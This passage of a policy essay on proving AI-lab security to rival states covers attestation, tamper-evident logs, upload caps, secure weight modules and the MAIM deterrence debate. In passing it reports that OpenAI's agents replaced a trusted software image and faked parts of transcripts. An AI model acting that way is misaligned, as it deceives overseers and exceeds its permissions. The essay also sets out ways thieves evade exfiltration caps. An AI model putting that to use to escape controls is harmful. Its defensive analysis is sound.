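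Her main reason is what she calls *demonstrable control*, the monitored side's ability to limit what a tool collects and check that the limit holds. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution does fairly well on this test. A human inspector does worse, because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but the inspector will still remember what they saw. AI does worst, because to prove that a system extracts only the agreed facts, its owner might have to reveal how it works, which may itself be a secret. AI can also combine details from many sources, so the host no longer knows which ones are safe to show.

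Vaynman also considers concealment. In 1979 the United States feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secrets about American spy satellites that could help it hide its missiles. Leaders in Congress asked whether satellites could still verify compliance with the new SALT II agreement. AI could worsen this problem by producing convincing fake images. A developer that offers logs or video as evidence of good security will have to show that they are genuine.

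Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that these problems make one another worse in AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs and let monitors check them. Each side fears spying, so it limits what monitors can see. The gaps leave doubt about whether it is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it can detect more violations but also infer more secrets. Even a series of bare totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can store the data until better AI is available to analyse it.

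The same could happen with evidence of security. If a developer withholds its alarm settings, a competitor might ask to watch an intrusion test instead, and the developer might then worry about what the observers will learn.

Daley gives no measurements to support the argument, and the cycle doesn't have to end in failure. The missile negotiators escaped a similar cycle by asking a narrower question. But they needed both sides to accept some remaining doubt, and governments often disagree about how much is tolerable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. No instrument could determine which number was right. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

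Daley's partial remedy is *filterability*, meaning that the monitored side can check that monitoring reveals the answer to the agreed question and as little else as possible. Cryptography and special hardware may help, though Daley regards it as unproven against a determined state.

### Guarding someone else's warheads

The closest precedent for a competitor's fear that a rival's AI will be captured is the fear that terrorists or rebels will seize another country's nuclear weapons. The United States has twice spent heavily to help a foreign government keep control of its nuclear weapons.

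After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Nunn-Lugar programme paid to secure and dismantle weapons across its former territory. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, credits the programme with eliminating more than 7,000 warheads and 387 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Russia accepted money and equipment from the United States, its former enemy, but restricted American access to some of its most sensitive weapons sites. Because destroyed warheads no longer need guarding, dismantling made the programme easier to verify than a promise of good security would have been.

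*U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) revealed that the United States had spent almost $100 million over six years on a classified programme to protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons. *U.S. Is Secretly Helping Pakistan Guard Nuclear Arms* (Fox News) reported that Pakistan accepted helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material, and training for its staff in the United States. But Pakistan wanted to keep its weapons. Agence France-Presse reported that it would not let American experts into its nuclear sites, or reveal where its warheads were or exactly how it used the equipment. An American official quoted in *Holes Emerge in Secret US Shield of Pakistan Nukes* (Quinn, 2007) said, "You are never sure what you really accomplished."

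The United States also withheld some of its best protection from Pakistan, which was withholding evidence that the rest of the American help was working. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) reports that the United States debated sharing *permissive action links*, which stop a warhead from detonating without the right codes. It decided that it could not, even though it had helped France and Russia with delicate points of nuclear security.

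Pakistan's refusal made sense. A list of warhead locations would have helped the United States or India destroy the warheads, and Pakistan could not be sure who would eventually read it. The aid may still have made the weapons safer, but it gave the United States little reassurance.

A competitor could help an AI developer defend itself without learning how well the defences work. The developer would probably refuse the competitor's equipment, since a likely thief could hide a backdoor in it. Published designs and research are easier to accept, because the developer can check them and build its own version. Using them would slightly lower the chance of theft, whether or not the developer disclosed that it had used them.

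### Delayed, summarised and confidential disclosure

*Delayed disclosure* suits weaknesses that a developer can fix. The developer fixes the weakness, then publishes what it was and how long it was exposed. The rival learns that the developer finds its own mistakes, but only after the period in which it most needed to know. Whoever controls the delay can also extend it. The New York Times held back its report on the Pakistan programme for three years at the White House's request. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) questioned that delay.

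*Summarised disclosure* gives the conclusion but withholds the method. Daley suggests a similar approach for tests of monitoring systems, where a panel that both sides trust sees the sensitive work and publishes its findings with a range of uncertainty. A good summary of a security test would include the date, the attackers' strength, which copies of the model were in scope and how many attempts succeeded. However, the reader cannot spot a bad test, such as one in which nobody tried to get in through the contractor's entrance.

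*Confidential disclosure* gives the details to a few recipients, such as a regulator, a foreign government or a third party that reports only whether the developer met the standard. Coe and Vaynman note that such a third party could in principle remove the trade-off between transparency and security, if both sides trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. That trust can fail, as the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows. Confidential disclosure also means that fewer people can check the developer's security for flaws, and a government that receives the evidence privately can't use it to answer critics at home who want an attack.

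A developer can combine all three, starting with what helps attackers least. It might publish its goals and standards, then add summaries of recent tests, and offer a few confidential details only if the competitor still has doubts. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, gives some support for starting with modest measures. Its study of arms control finds that verification rises only partly with risk, and that the less intrusive measures would transfer most easily to AI.

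The developer should stop disclosing details once the competitor is confident enough to hold off, since more detail would help thieves without changing the competitor's decision. But the developer can't observe that confidence directly, and a competitor that also wants the secrets has an incentive to keep saying it is unconvinced. One safeguard is to agree in advance which evidence would settle each question, so that the competitor has to give a new reason if it asks for more.

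## Can security be proven without revealing the defences?

A rival that distrusts both the developer and the auditors will want evidence that neither could have faked, even if it agreed on the questions in advance. Cryptography and special hardware can supply some of that evidence without exposing the defences, and the AAL-4 audits described earlier would depend on them. But each tool proves only a narrow claim, which is easy to mistake for a broader one.

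### What a chip can prove about its software

*Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. It usually works like this:

1. The chip's maker builds a secret signing key into the chip and certifies a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. This fingerprint is called a *measurement*, and changing one character of the software changes it completely.
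3. A verifier, who may be on another continent, sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with that number, so nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
5. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the measurement with the value for software it has already examined and approved.

If everything matches and the key is still secret, a genuine chip from that maker has loaded exactly the approved software. A developer could use this to show that the program controlling access to its weights is the version that requires two people's approval. Attestation could also have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents replaced a trusted software image, because any machine that loaded the substitute would have produced the wrong measurement.

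Attestation's main gap is that it cannot rule out other copies of the weights, because it only shows what one machine runs. Every chip in a developer's main data centre could pass while a forgotten copy sat on a research server. Approved software may also contain flaws, and it will carry out commands from an intruder who has stolen the right passwords.

*Confidential computing* combines attestation with encrypted memory, which is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading what a program is processing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced versions for AI chips. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to test a model confidentially. But Gekker and colleagues found that makers have no common format for attestations, and that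 most work so far protects models in use rather than in training.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A *tamper-evident log* lets a developer prove that it hasn't changed its records. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the developer sends its rival the latest fingerprint every day, the rival learns nothing about the entries but can later detect any change to them.

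Suppose the log records every time someone opens the weight storage. A year later, the rival picks an entry at random and asks to see it. If the developer has arranged the fingerprints in a tree, it can prove that the entry belongs to a log of a million entries by revealing about 20 other fingerprints, while keeping the remaining entries secret. This supports the claim that nobody has edited the access record since the developer sent each fingerprint.

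A tamper-evident log doesn't show that the record was true to begin with. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked small parts of some transcripts, and such a log would have preserved the fakes. The log also can't reveal access that nobody recorded, so the equipment that writes the entries needs its own protection.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a standard illustration, a woman wants to convince her colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours. One is red and the other is green, but they feel identical. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She can see the colours, so she can always tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would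 be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he hasn't learned which is red.

Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs can prove statements about secret data without revealing it. A developer could prove, for example, that each entry in its access log has signatures from two different people on its approved staff list. A rival would learn that the log follows the two-person rule, but a spy reading the proof wouldn't learn whom to bribe. The proof covers only the data, so it would not rule out one person using two people's passwords.

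Proving that a large model did its calculations correctly is much harder. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the time needed at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for models the size of Meta's Llama 2 (2023). At 500 seconds a token, proving a 200-token answer would take more than a day. Checking signatures in a log takes far less computation, so proofs about who approved what are probably much closer to practical use than proofs about what a model did.

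### A cap on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data would delay a thief trying to steal a model's weights. A one-terabyte weight file contains 8 trillion bits, so sending it out takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, at 10 gigabits a second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

The delay helps only if someone notices the theft. If staff had a 1% chance of noticing it each day, they would have about a 61% chance of noticing it within 93 days and almost no chance within 13 minutes.

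A rival could check such a cap without seeing anything inside the building. It could inspect a connection that physically cannot send data faster than the cap, or attach a meter that counts bits without being able to read them. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) describes a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance for people, electricity and cables. Splitters on the outgoing cable would feed several independent meters, some made using unusual processes in case the normal supply chain contained a backdoor. The meters could show their readings on a display rather than connect to the internet. In an arrangement between rivals, each side could supply a meter.

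Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its weights, as part of security measures it described as protection against non-state attackers. These controls aren't built into hardware, so an outsider can't check them just by inspecting a cable.

A tight cap on outgoing data is easiest to apply where no customers use the model. Rinberg and colleagues note that a company serving customers often has to move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of its data centres each day. If 300 gigabytes of that were outgoing, the cap would have to be at least 28 megabits a second.

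| Cap on outgoing data | Time to remove a 1 TB file | Time if the thief shrinks it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 28 megabits a second | 3.3 days | 8 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |

A Redwood Research post suggests reducing the outgoing traffic. A weaker model, which the developer wouldn't much mind losing, would run both inside and outside the protected building. The strong model, kept inside, would send out only the information needed to correct the weak model's predictions. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, a trillion tokens would take 12.5 gigabytes, about one-eightieth of a one-terabyte model. But a popular model may write far more than a trillion tokens, and the post's main uncertainty is the ratio of output to model size. Its author, who says he isn't a security expert, gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply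 forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, try to stop thieves from hiding weights in the model's ordinary answers. Much of the randomness in a model's choice of words comes from a number called a seed. An isolated server can reuse the seed to check whether the model would have chosen the words in an answer. Small differences between runs still leave a thief some room to hide data. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for theft. They estimate that a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days. A rival relying on this method would also have to trust the server that does the checking.

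### How a thief gets around the cap

The most obvious way around an upload cap is to compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) concludes that this makes theft easier, but that upload limits are still one of the most effective defences. A rival should therefore base the cap on the smallest version of the model that would still be dangerous, not on the size of the original file.

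Extra connections also weaken the cap. Twenty connections, each limited to 1 megabit a second, could together send out a terabyte in less than five days. The cap has to apply to all connections combined, and someone has to look for connections that aren't on the plans. A thief could also encode information in the timing of permitted messages, so the meters have to measure more than the messages' contents.

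A thief could also carry the weights out, since a one-terabyte memory card is smaller than a fingernail. Redwood Research proposes searching everyone who leaves and having maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Even then, a metal detector might miss an unusual storage device.

A verified cap therefore supports the claim that sending the weights out through the known cables would have taken at least a certain time, but it offers little reassurance about takeover.

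### Why would states need to verify each other's weight security?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China might check that each was following an agreement on AI. Suppose they agreed that a powerful model could run only with certain safeguards. To verify this, each would have to know where every copy of the other's model was running and that every copy had the safeguards, because one unknown copy could defeat the agreement.

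They consider the most promising option to be keeping the weights in the data centre where the developer trained them, or in a few others, and monitoring those sites closely. Security then becomes part of the evidence that a state is complying, so the other state has to be able to verify that security. They rate the approach as moderately feasible, with one to five years of development.

The weights would have to be secure even against their owner, because the government running the data centre might smuggle out a copy to use secretly. The competitor in the opening example is willing to let the present owner use the AI, so it only needs evidence that nobody else can take it. But if the owner might secretly give a copy to an ally, the competitor also needs evidence that the weights are secure against the owner.

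Scher and Thiergart also consider encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. A thief who copied the encrypted file couldn't use it without breaking into one of those chips. A more speculative idea is to run one small part of the model only in a monitored central data centre, so that copies elsewhere would be useless. That part would have to be very hard to reproduce, or a thief could train a replacement.

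### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, drawing on 18 expert interviews, propose six ways for states to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They designed these mainly to check what a state does with its AI chips, but most could also support claims about security. The table lists one possible security claim for each.

| Layer | How it works | A security claim it could support | Readiness |
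|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they run | Only approved software handles the weights | Limited versions exist, but attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices sample the data passing between chips | No large, unexplained transfers took place | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | No intruder made heavy use of the chips | Technical problems remain unsolved |
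| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Staff know of no undeclared copies | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | Staff follow the two-person rule in practice | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | States collect evidence secretly | No sign that anyone has stolen the weights | Already in use |

Each layer, in its full version, is meant to work on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The layers also support one another. For example, tampering with the chips in a large data centre would probably involve several people, any of whom might tell an inspector.

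The layers that depend on people are closest to being ready, but it isn't clear how reliable they are. A state could limit a violation to a few loyal employees. Automation may also reduce the number of people who know what a developer is doing. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, and a future model may need far fewer.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about the timing, and estimate that a government could have minimal versions of many tools within months, and stronger ones within a few years, if it made verification a priority.

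### A vault that also runs the model

Even with confidential computing, a flaw in any of dozens of hardware and software components could expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a *secure weight module*, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside. It would receive questions and return answers, but it would have no general-purpose operating system and no hardware command for copying the weights.

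The experts consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among areas of AI security work. Because the module is simple, it could be possible to prove mathematically that parts of its design work as intended, which is probably impractical for an ordinary AI chip. The module could also attest that it was genuine before a developer loaded any weights, and rivals might accept it as a way to verify where a model was running.

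Nobody has built the module yet, and a complete one is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that making hardware resistant to tampering by the most capable states will take 18 months to four years. The module is mainly for running finished models, so a developer would still need to protect or destroy any copies left over from training.

Someone who collects enough of the model's answers can also train an imitation of it without touching the weights, which is called *distillation*. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less detailed answers, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they regard the problem as unsolved for many uses. So a rival could have perfect proof that the weights never left the module and still not know whether someone had copied much of what the model can do.

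### What if the rival doesn't trust the hardware?

Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat the protections of confidential-computing hardware. These attacks are especially worrying here because the developer making the claim has physical access to the hardware. If the developer can extract a chip's signing key, it can forge attestations for software that the chip never ran. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own confidential-computing technologies and those of its competitor AMD.

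Attestation can still help a competitor tell careful developers from careless ones, even if it wouldn't convince a government that expected determined cheating. A merely careless developer wouldn't attack its own chips to forge the evidence. To do that, an insecure developer would have to know about its weakness and risk an employee revealing the fraud. Cameras and tamper-evident seals would make forgery harder.

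A Chinese official might also distrust an attestation from an Nvidia chip because the American government could pressure Nvidia to sign false ones. American officials would have the same doubts about Huawei. Baker and colleagues' main reply is to check the chips with separate equipment. Both sides would agree on a simple, published design for a meter or network tap and oversee its manufacture. The developer would check that the device couldn't spy on it or sabotage its systems, and its rival would check that the device couldn't give false readings.

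Either side could then choose some devices at random and have experts take them apart. Experts can also take apart AI chips, removing one layer at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. To catch a backdoor in the chip's design, they also need to examine the design, which the maker may not want to share.

Destructive testing is much better at detecting widespread tampering than a single altered chip. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and someone has altered 1% of them. Destroying 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. This costs $9 million at $30,000 a chip, the price that Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100. If only one chip has been altered, which could be enough to leak an important key, the same test has only a 3% chance of finding it.

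Secrets can also leak through repeated questions. Suppose a rival can ask whether an alarm sounds when someone copies more than a given amount of data. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find the alarm's threshold among 1,024 possible values. The developer can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance, limiting how often the rival can ask them and answering only "pass" or "fail". It should also count the answers it has given to everyone, since two rivals might share theirs.

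### Managed access in practice

Inspectors can do some of the checks for which the technology doesn't exist yet. They can work under *managed access*, which means agreed limits on what they may see, record and take away. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a state facing a surprise inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. If it keeps them out of a room, it has to make a reasonable effort to address their concern another way.

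Inspectors checking a cap on an AI data centre's outgoing data could leave their phones at the gate and walk around the building with an escort. They would count the outgoing cables, compare them with the plans, examine the seals on the meters and note whether the metered total had stayed below the cap. They wouldn't need to see the staff list, the alarm settings or the room with the weights. Ideally, inspectors would first visit during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, because hidden rooms and pipes are easier to find before the walls are finished.

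To answer some questions, inspectors must run tests on the developer's model or data. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that neither side controls alone. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers in an inner room, so they could trust the results. The developer would control the outer room, block radio signals and search everyone who left, so it could limit what information got out. Such clusters still have to be built, but they don't require every AI chip in the world to have perfect security.

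Managed access works only at sites that inspectors know about. They could check every cable at a developer's declared data centres and still miss a copy of the weights in an undeclared one, unless a whistleblower or a spy told them where to look.

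## Does a more secure rival make preemption less likely?

Good security protects a developer whatever its competitors think. Whether it also makes them less likely to attack is less obvious. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. The competitor would leave the AI alone if its present owner were sure to keep control of it.
2. The competitor might attack because it fears that someone else will capture the AI.
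3. Better security makes capture less likely.
4. The competitor can tell that the rival's security is good.
5. Better security doesn't also give the competitor a new reason to attack.

If all five are true, proof of good security can lower the competitor's estimate of the risk enough that attacking looks worse than accepting that risk. But some strategists doubt that a state would tolerate any foreign owner having the most powerful AI, and they think strong defences could themselves provoke an attack.

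### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known version of this view is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the theory and answers its critics.

MAIM concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. If only one state had it, that state might be able to defeat any rival, perhaps even a nuclear-armed one, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure the others. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project to build it before the project succeeded, probably starting with hacking and escalating to missile strikes on data centres if necessary. A state that expects to be sabotaged has much less to gain from trying to become dominant.

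Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before anyone can use it as a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja say that one trigger for doing so should be *intelligence recursion*, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. On this view, a rival might be tolerable while it sells ordinary AI products, but not once it hands its research over to AI systems, however well it guards the result.

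MAIM works only if each side's project stays vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. If a state does so anyway and rejects demands for transparency, they think others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. A developer that built the isolated networks and shielded rooms of the SL5 draft could look belligerent even if it only wanted to prevent theft.

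Yet the original MAIM proposal also calls for better protection of model weights, to keep powerful AI away from terrorists. Transparent data centres could ease this conflict by guarding the weights while letting inspectors see what the chips are doing. A competitor could then check that no recursion was under way without being able to copy the model. This would only help the competitor decide whether to sabotage the project, not ensure that sabotage would work.

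In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not pursue the fifth security level. Rivals could then see more of one another's projects and disable them by hacking instead of with missiles. He leaves open whether anyone should favour MAIM. He advises people who would rather see the United States race ahead to do nearly the opposite and harden data centres in advance.

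### Can a developer stop thieves without stopping saboteurs?

The conflict is smaller if defences against theft leave sabotage possible. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that nobody can maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. But he points out that hardening a data centre against a missile is very different from hardening software against a hacker or an employee against bribery. The table gives rough judgements for a few measures.

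| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on covert sabotage | Effect on a missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Much harder | Little change | None |
| Fewer copies of the weights | Harder | Easier, since there are fewer copies to destroy | Easier, for the same reason |
| Isolated network and supervised access | Harder | Harder | None |
| Two-person approval of changes to training | Little change | Harder | None |
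| Underground site with its own power | Little change | Somewhat harder | Harder |

A developer can therefore protect its weights quite well from theft while leaving itself open to sabotage. It could cap outgoing data, keep very few copies, and build in a remote place with exposed power lines.

Protection against takeover is much harder to separate from protection against sabotage. Ruining a training run and planting a secret loyalty both require changing the data or code without anyone noticing, so a developer that can prevent the second can probably prevent the first. A competitor that fears takeover needs reassurance about that as well as theft, so a rival can't fully reassure it while remaining open to quiet sabotage.

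States could still attack data centres from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. A missile strike is far more likely than a hack to start a war, so better security could make war more likely even if it made attacks rarer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitor has a 20% chance of hacking a rival's poorly defended project, and that a hack has a 2% chance of leading to war. The overall chance of war is 0.4%. If the rival improves its defences, the competitor has only a 5% chance of attacking, but it would have to use missiles, which have a 30% chance of leading to war. The overall chance of war rises to 1.5%, nearly four times as high. In this example, better security would make war less likely only if it cut the chance of a missile strike below about 1.3%.

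### The case for hardening

Other strategists think hardening makes peace more stable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to retaliate. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. He also wants the United States and its rival to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

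*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict partly by making the AI industry more resilient. In the earlier volume, Mueller writes that most measures that protect AI from attack add little to their owner's power to attack others, so a rival has less reason to fear them than to fear a new missile.

But the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because an AI project that survives behind strong defences may be much more powerful a year later, whereas a missile in its silo will not be. A competitor that expects the project to gain a sudden and decisive lead could find those defences alarming because they protect the growth it fears. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so he sees no single moment at which a competitor would have to act or submit.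 Much of his disagreement with Hendrycks and Khoja stems from this forecast.

The disagreement hardly matters for a competitor that fears only capture. If the rival's defences also block sabotage, the competitor has less to fear from leaving the rival alone and would gain less by attacking.

### Does security make the race worse?

If nobody can steal a leader's model weights, the leader can keep its lead for longer. That makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening, so both sides may race harder. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, few would pay to train one because nobody would profit from it. If theft were impossible, whoever built extremely powerful AI first could dominate everyone else, so everyone would have a huge incentive to race.

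Stealing a rival's models may also be a substitute for attacking it. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own developers fell behind. A reader of their essay commented that weight theft is arguably a kind of MAIM attack, because it narrows the gap between states. Mueller thinks China might even prefer to let the United States pay for the pioneering research and then copy it. In that case, sabotaging American developers would destroy the research China hoped to use.

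If theft becomes impossible, a state with a weak AI programme has fewer ways to avoid falling behind. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a state, for example Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it no longer had any hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Better security can make preemption more likely, as a version of the opening example shows. Suppose a competitor considers a rival intolerable and would lose 100 units if the rival's owner kept sole control of its AI. The competitor would still lose 40 by attacking first. If it can steal a copy of the AI, it loses only 20, because it is no longer far behind. With an 80% chance of stealing one, it expects to lose 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100, or 36 units, so it prefers theft to attack. If the rival's security improves and the chance drops to 50%, the expected loss from trying theft rises to 60 and the competitor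 attacks.

But a competitor can't stop others from exploiting the same weak security. Suppose three hostile groups, such as criminals and third states, each have a 20% chance of stealing the same weights. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%. If that costs the competitor 200 units, as in the opening example, its expected loss from relying on theft rises from 36 to about 116. Insecure weights could keep the peace between two great powers only if almost nobody else could steal them. *Hot Take* concedes that the case for better security is much stronger for people who mainly worry about misuse.

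SL4 is roughly the compromise that follows from this argument, because it should stop criminals and routine state operations but not the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Rival governments might even agree on it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show how shared risks, including the spread of dangerous AI, could create conditions for cooperation between rivals. But a developer would probably find it hard to defend this limit on its security to its customers, and several states could still get in.

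Easy theft doesn't necessarily slow the race either. *Hot Take* finds it puzzling that OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round when governments could almost certainly steal its models. Investors may expect to earn their money back before a thief can catch up. Thieves also need chips, and Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even if it had the same models. If weak security hasn't discouraged investment much, better security may not increase it much. Theft could even speed up the race by giving laggards a better starting point and leaders a reason to hurry to the next model.

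A longer lead worsens the power-shift problem, which makes good intentions hard to prove. Better security can't solve that problem, so a state that fears the leader itself would need some other reassurance.

### Why a promise of better security might invite an attack

The strongest defences take years to build, and competitors may anticipate them because the SL5 draft and its target dates are public. A competitor that thinks it may one day need to sabotage a rival could decide to do so before those defences are in place.

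A competitor may sabotage a rival it currently finds tolerable if new defences will soon make sabotage impossible. Suppose the competitor thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival will become intolerable. The competitor loses 10 units if the rival stays tolerable, 40 if it sabotages the rival, and 200 if the rival becomes intolerable and nobody can stop it. If sabotage will remain possible, the competitor can wait and sabotage the rival only if it becomes intolerable, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40, or 19 units. If new defences will soon rule out sabotage, the expected loss from waiting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 200, or 67 units. The competitor would lose only 40 by sabotaging the rival now, so it does that instead of waiting.

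In Fearon's terms, this attack is preventive rather than preemptive. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually isn't. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though much of what they describe would count as preventive.

A competitor that fears only capture should have the opposite reaction to the same announcement. Suppose the competitor thinks its rival has a 30% chance of losing its AI if nothing changes, which is high enough to justify an attack. The rival then presents a credible plan to cut the chance to 10% during the work and 5% afterwards. The total chance becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%, and the expected loss from leaving the rival alone drops from 67 units to just under 38, so the competitor does better to wait.

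A developer can reduce the danger of an early attack by choosing what to build first. A cap on outgoing data is fairly quick to install and does little to prevent sabotage, so it gives a hostile competitor little reason to hurry. An underground data centre takes years to build and would worry such a competitor most. A developer could also finish some work before announcing it, but competitors who fear capture would stay worried until then. They might also discover the work and wonder why the developer had hidden it.

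### Would rivals know when to attack?

MAIM's critics doubt that states could observe one another well enough for it to work. In a hypothetical from the AI Frontiers essay, American officials notice China stockpiling advanced chips and assume it is building superintelligence. They sabotage the project, but China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. A state could also make the opposite mistake if it counted every chip but missed a new algorithm that made them far more useful.

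*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the theory is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A developer could also automate its research gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

Sabotage may not achieve enough either. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects but never stopped them.

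Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They cite projections that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to test which attacks would qualify.

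If the critics are right, a developer that stays vulnerable for the sake of MAIM gives up protection against thieves and gets little stability in return. Poor visibility also makes some kinds of proof more valuable, because a competitor that can't tell what its rival is building may still be able to check who controls it.

### How likely is an attack at all?

Several of these writers think a large attack is unlikely. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither seems to be considering it. According to most of the reports he has seen, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Wildeford and Delaney add that even a cyberattack could be too risky, because the United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review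 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons.

Delaney is less confident that states will hold back. He estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development. If his guesses are right, the first two imply a 42% chance of a seriously damaging attack, though that includes hacking as well as missiles.

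Small, deniable attacks seem much more plausible than a bombing campaign. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI cost so little that a state might try them even with a poor chance of success. Better security may therefore do more to prevent covert sabotage than open war, which fear of retaliation already discourages.

### Four kinds of rival

Proof of security helps most when a competitor would tolerate its rival but doubts that the rival can keep control of its AI.

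| Rival | Competitor's position without proof | What proof of security changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable and secure | It may attack by mistake, because it can't tell that the AI is safe from capture | It removes the main reason to attack |
| Tolerable but insecure | It has a real reason to fear capture | The rival has no honest proof to offer, but a believable plan for better security may persuade the competitor to wait |
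| Intolerable and secure | It fears the present owner and may overestimate its own chance of stealing or sabotaging the AI | It may discourage an attack by showing that sabotage would fail, or push the competitor towards missiles |
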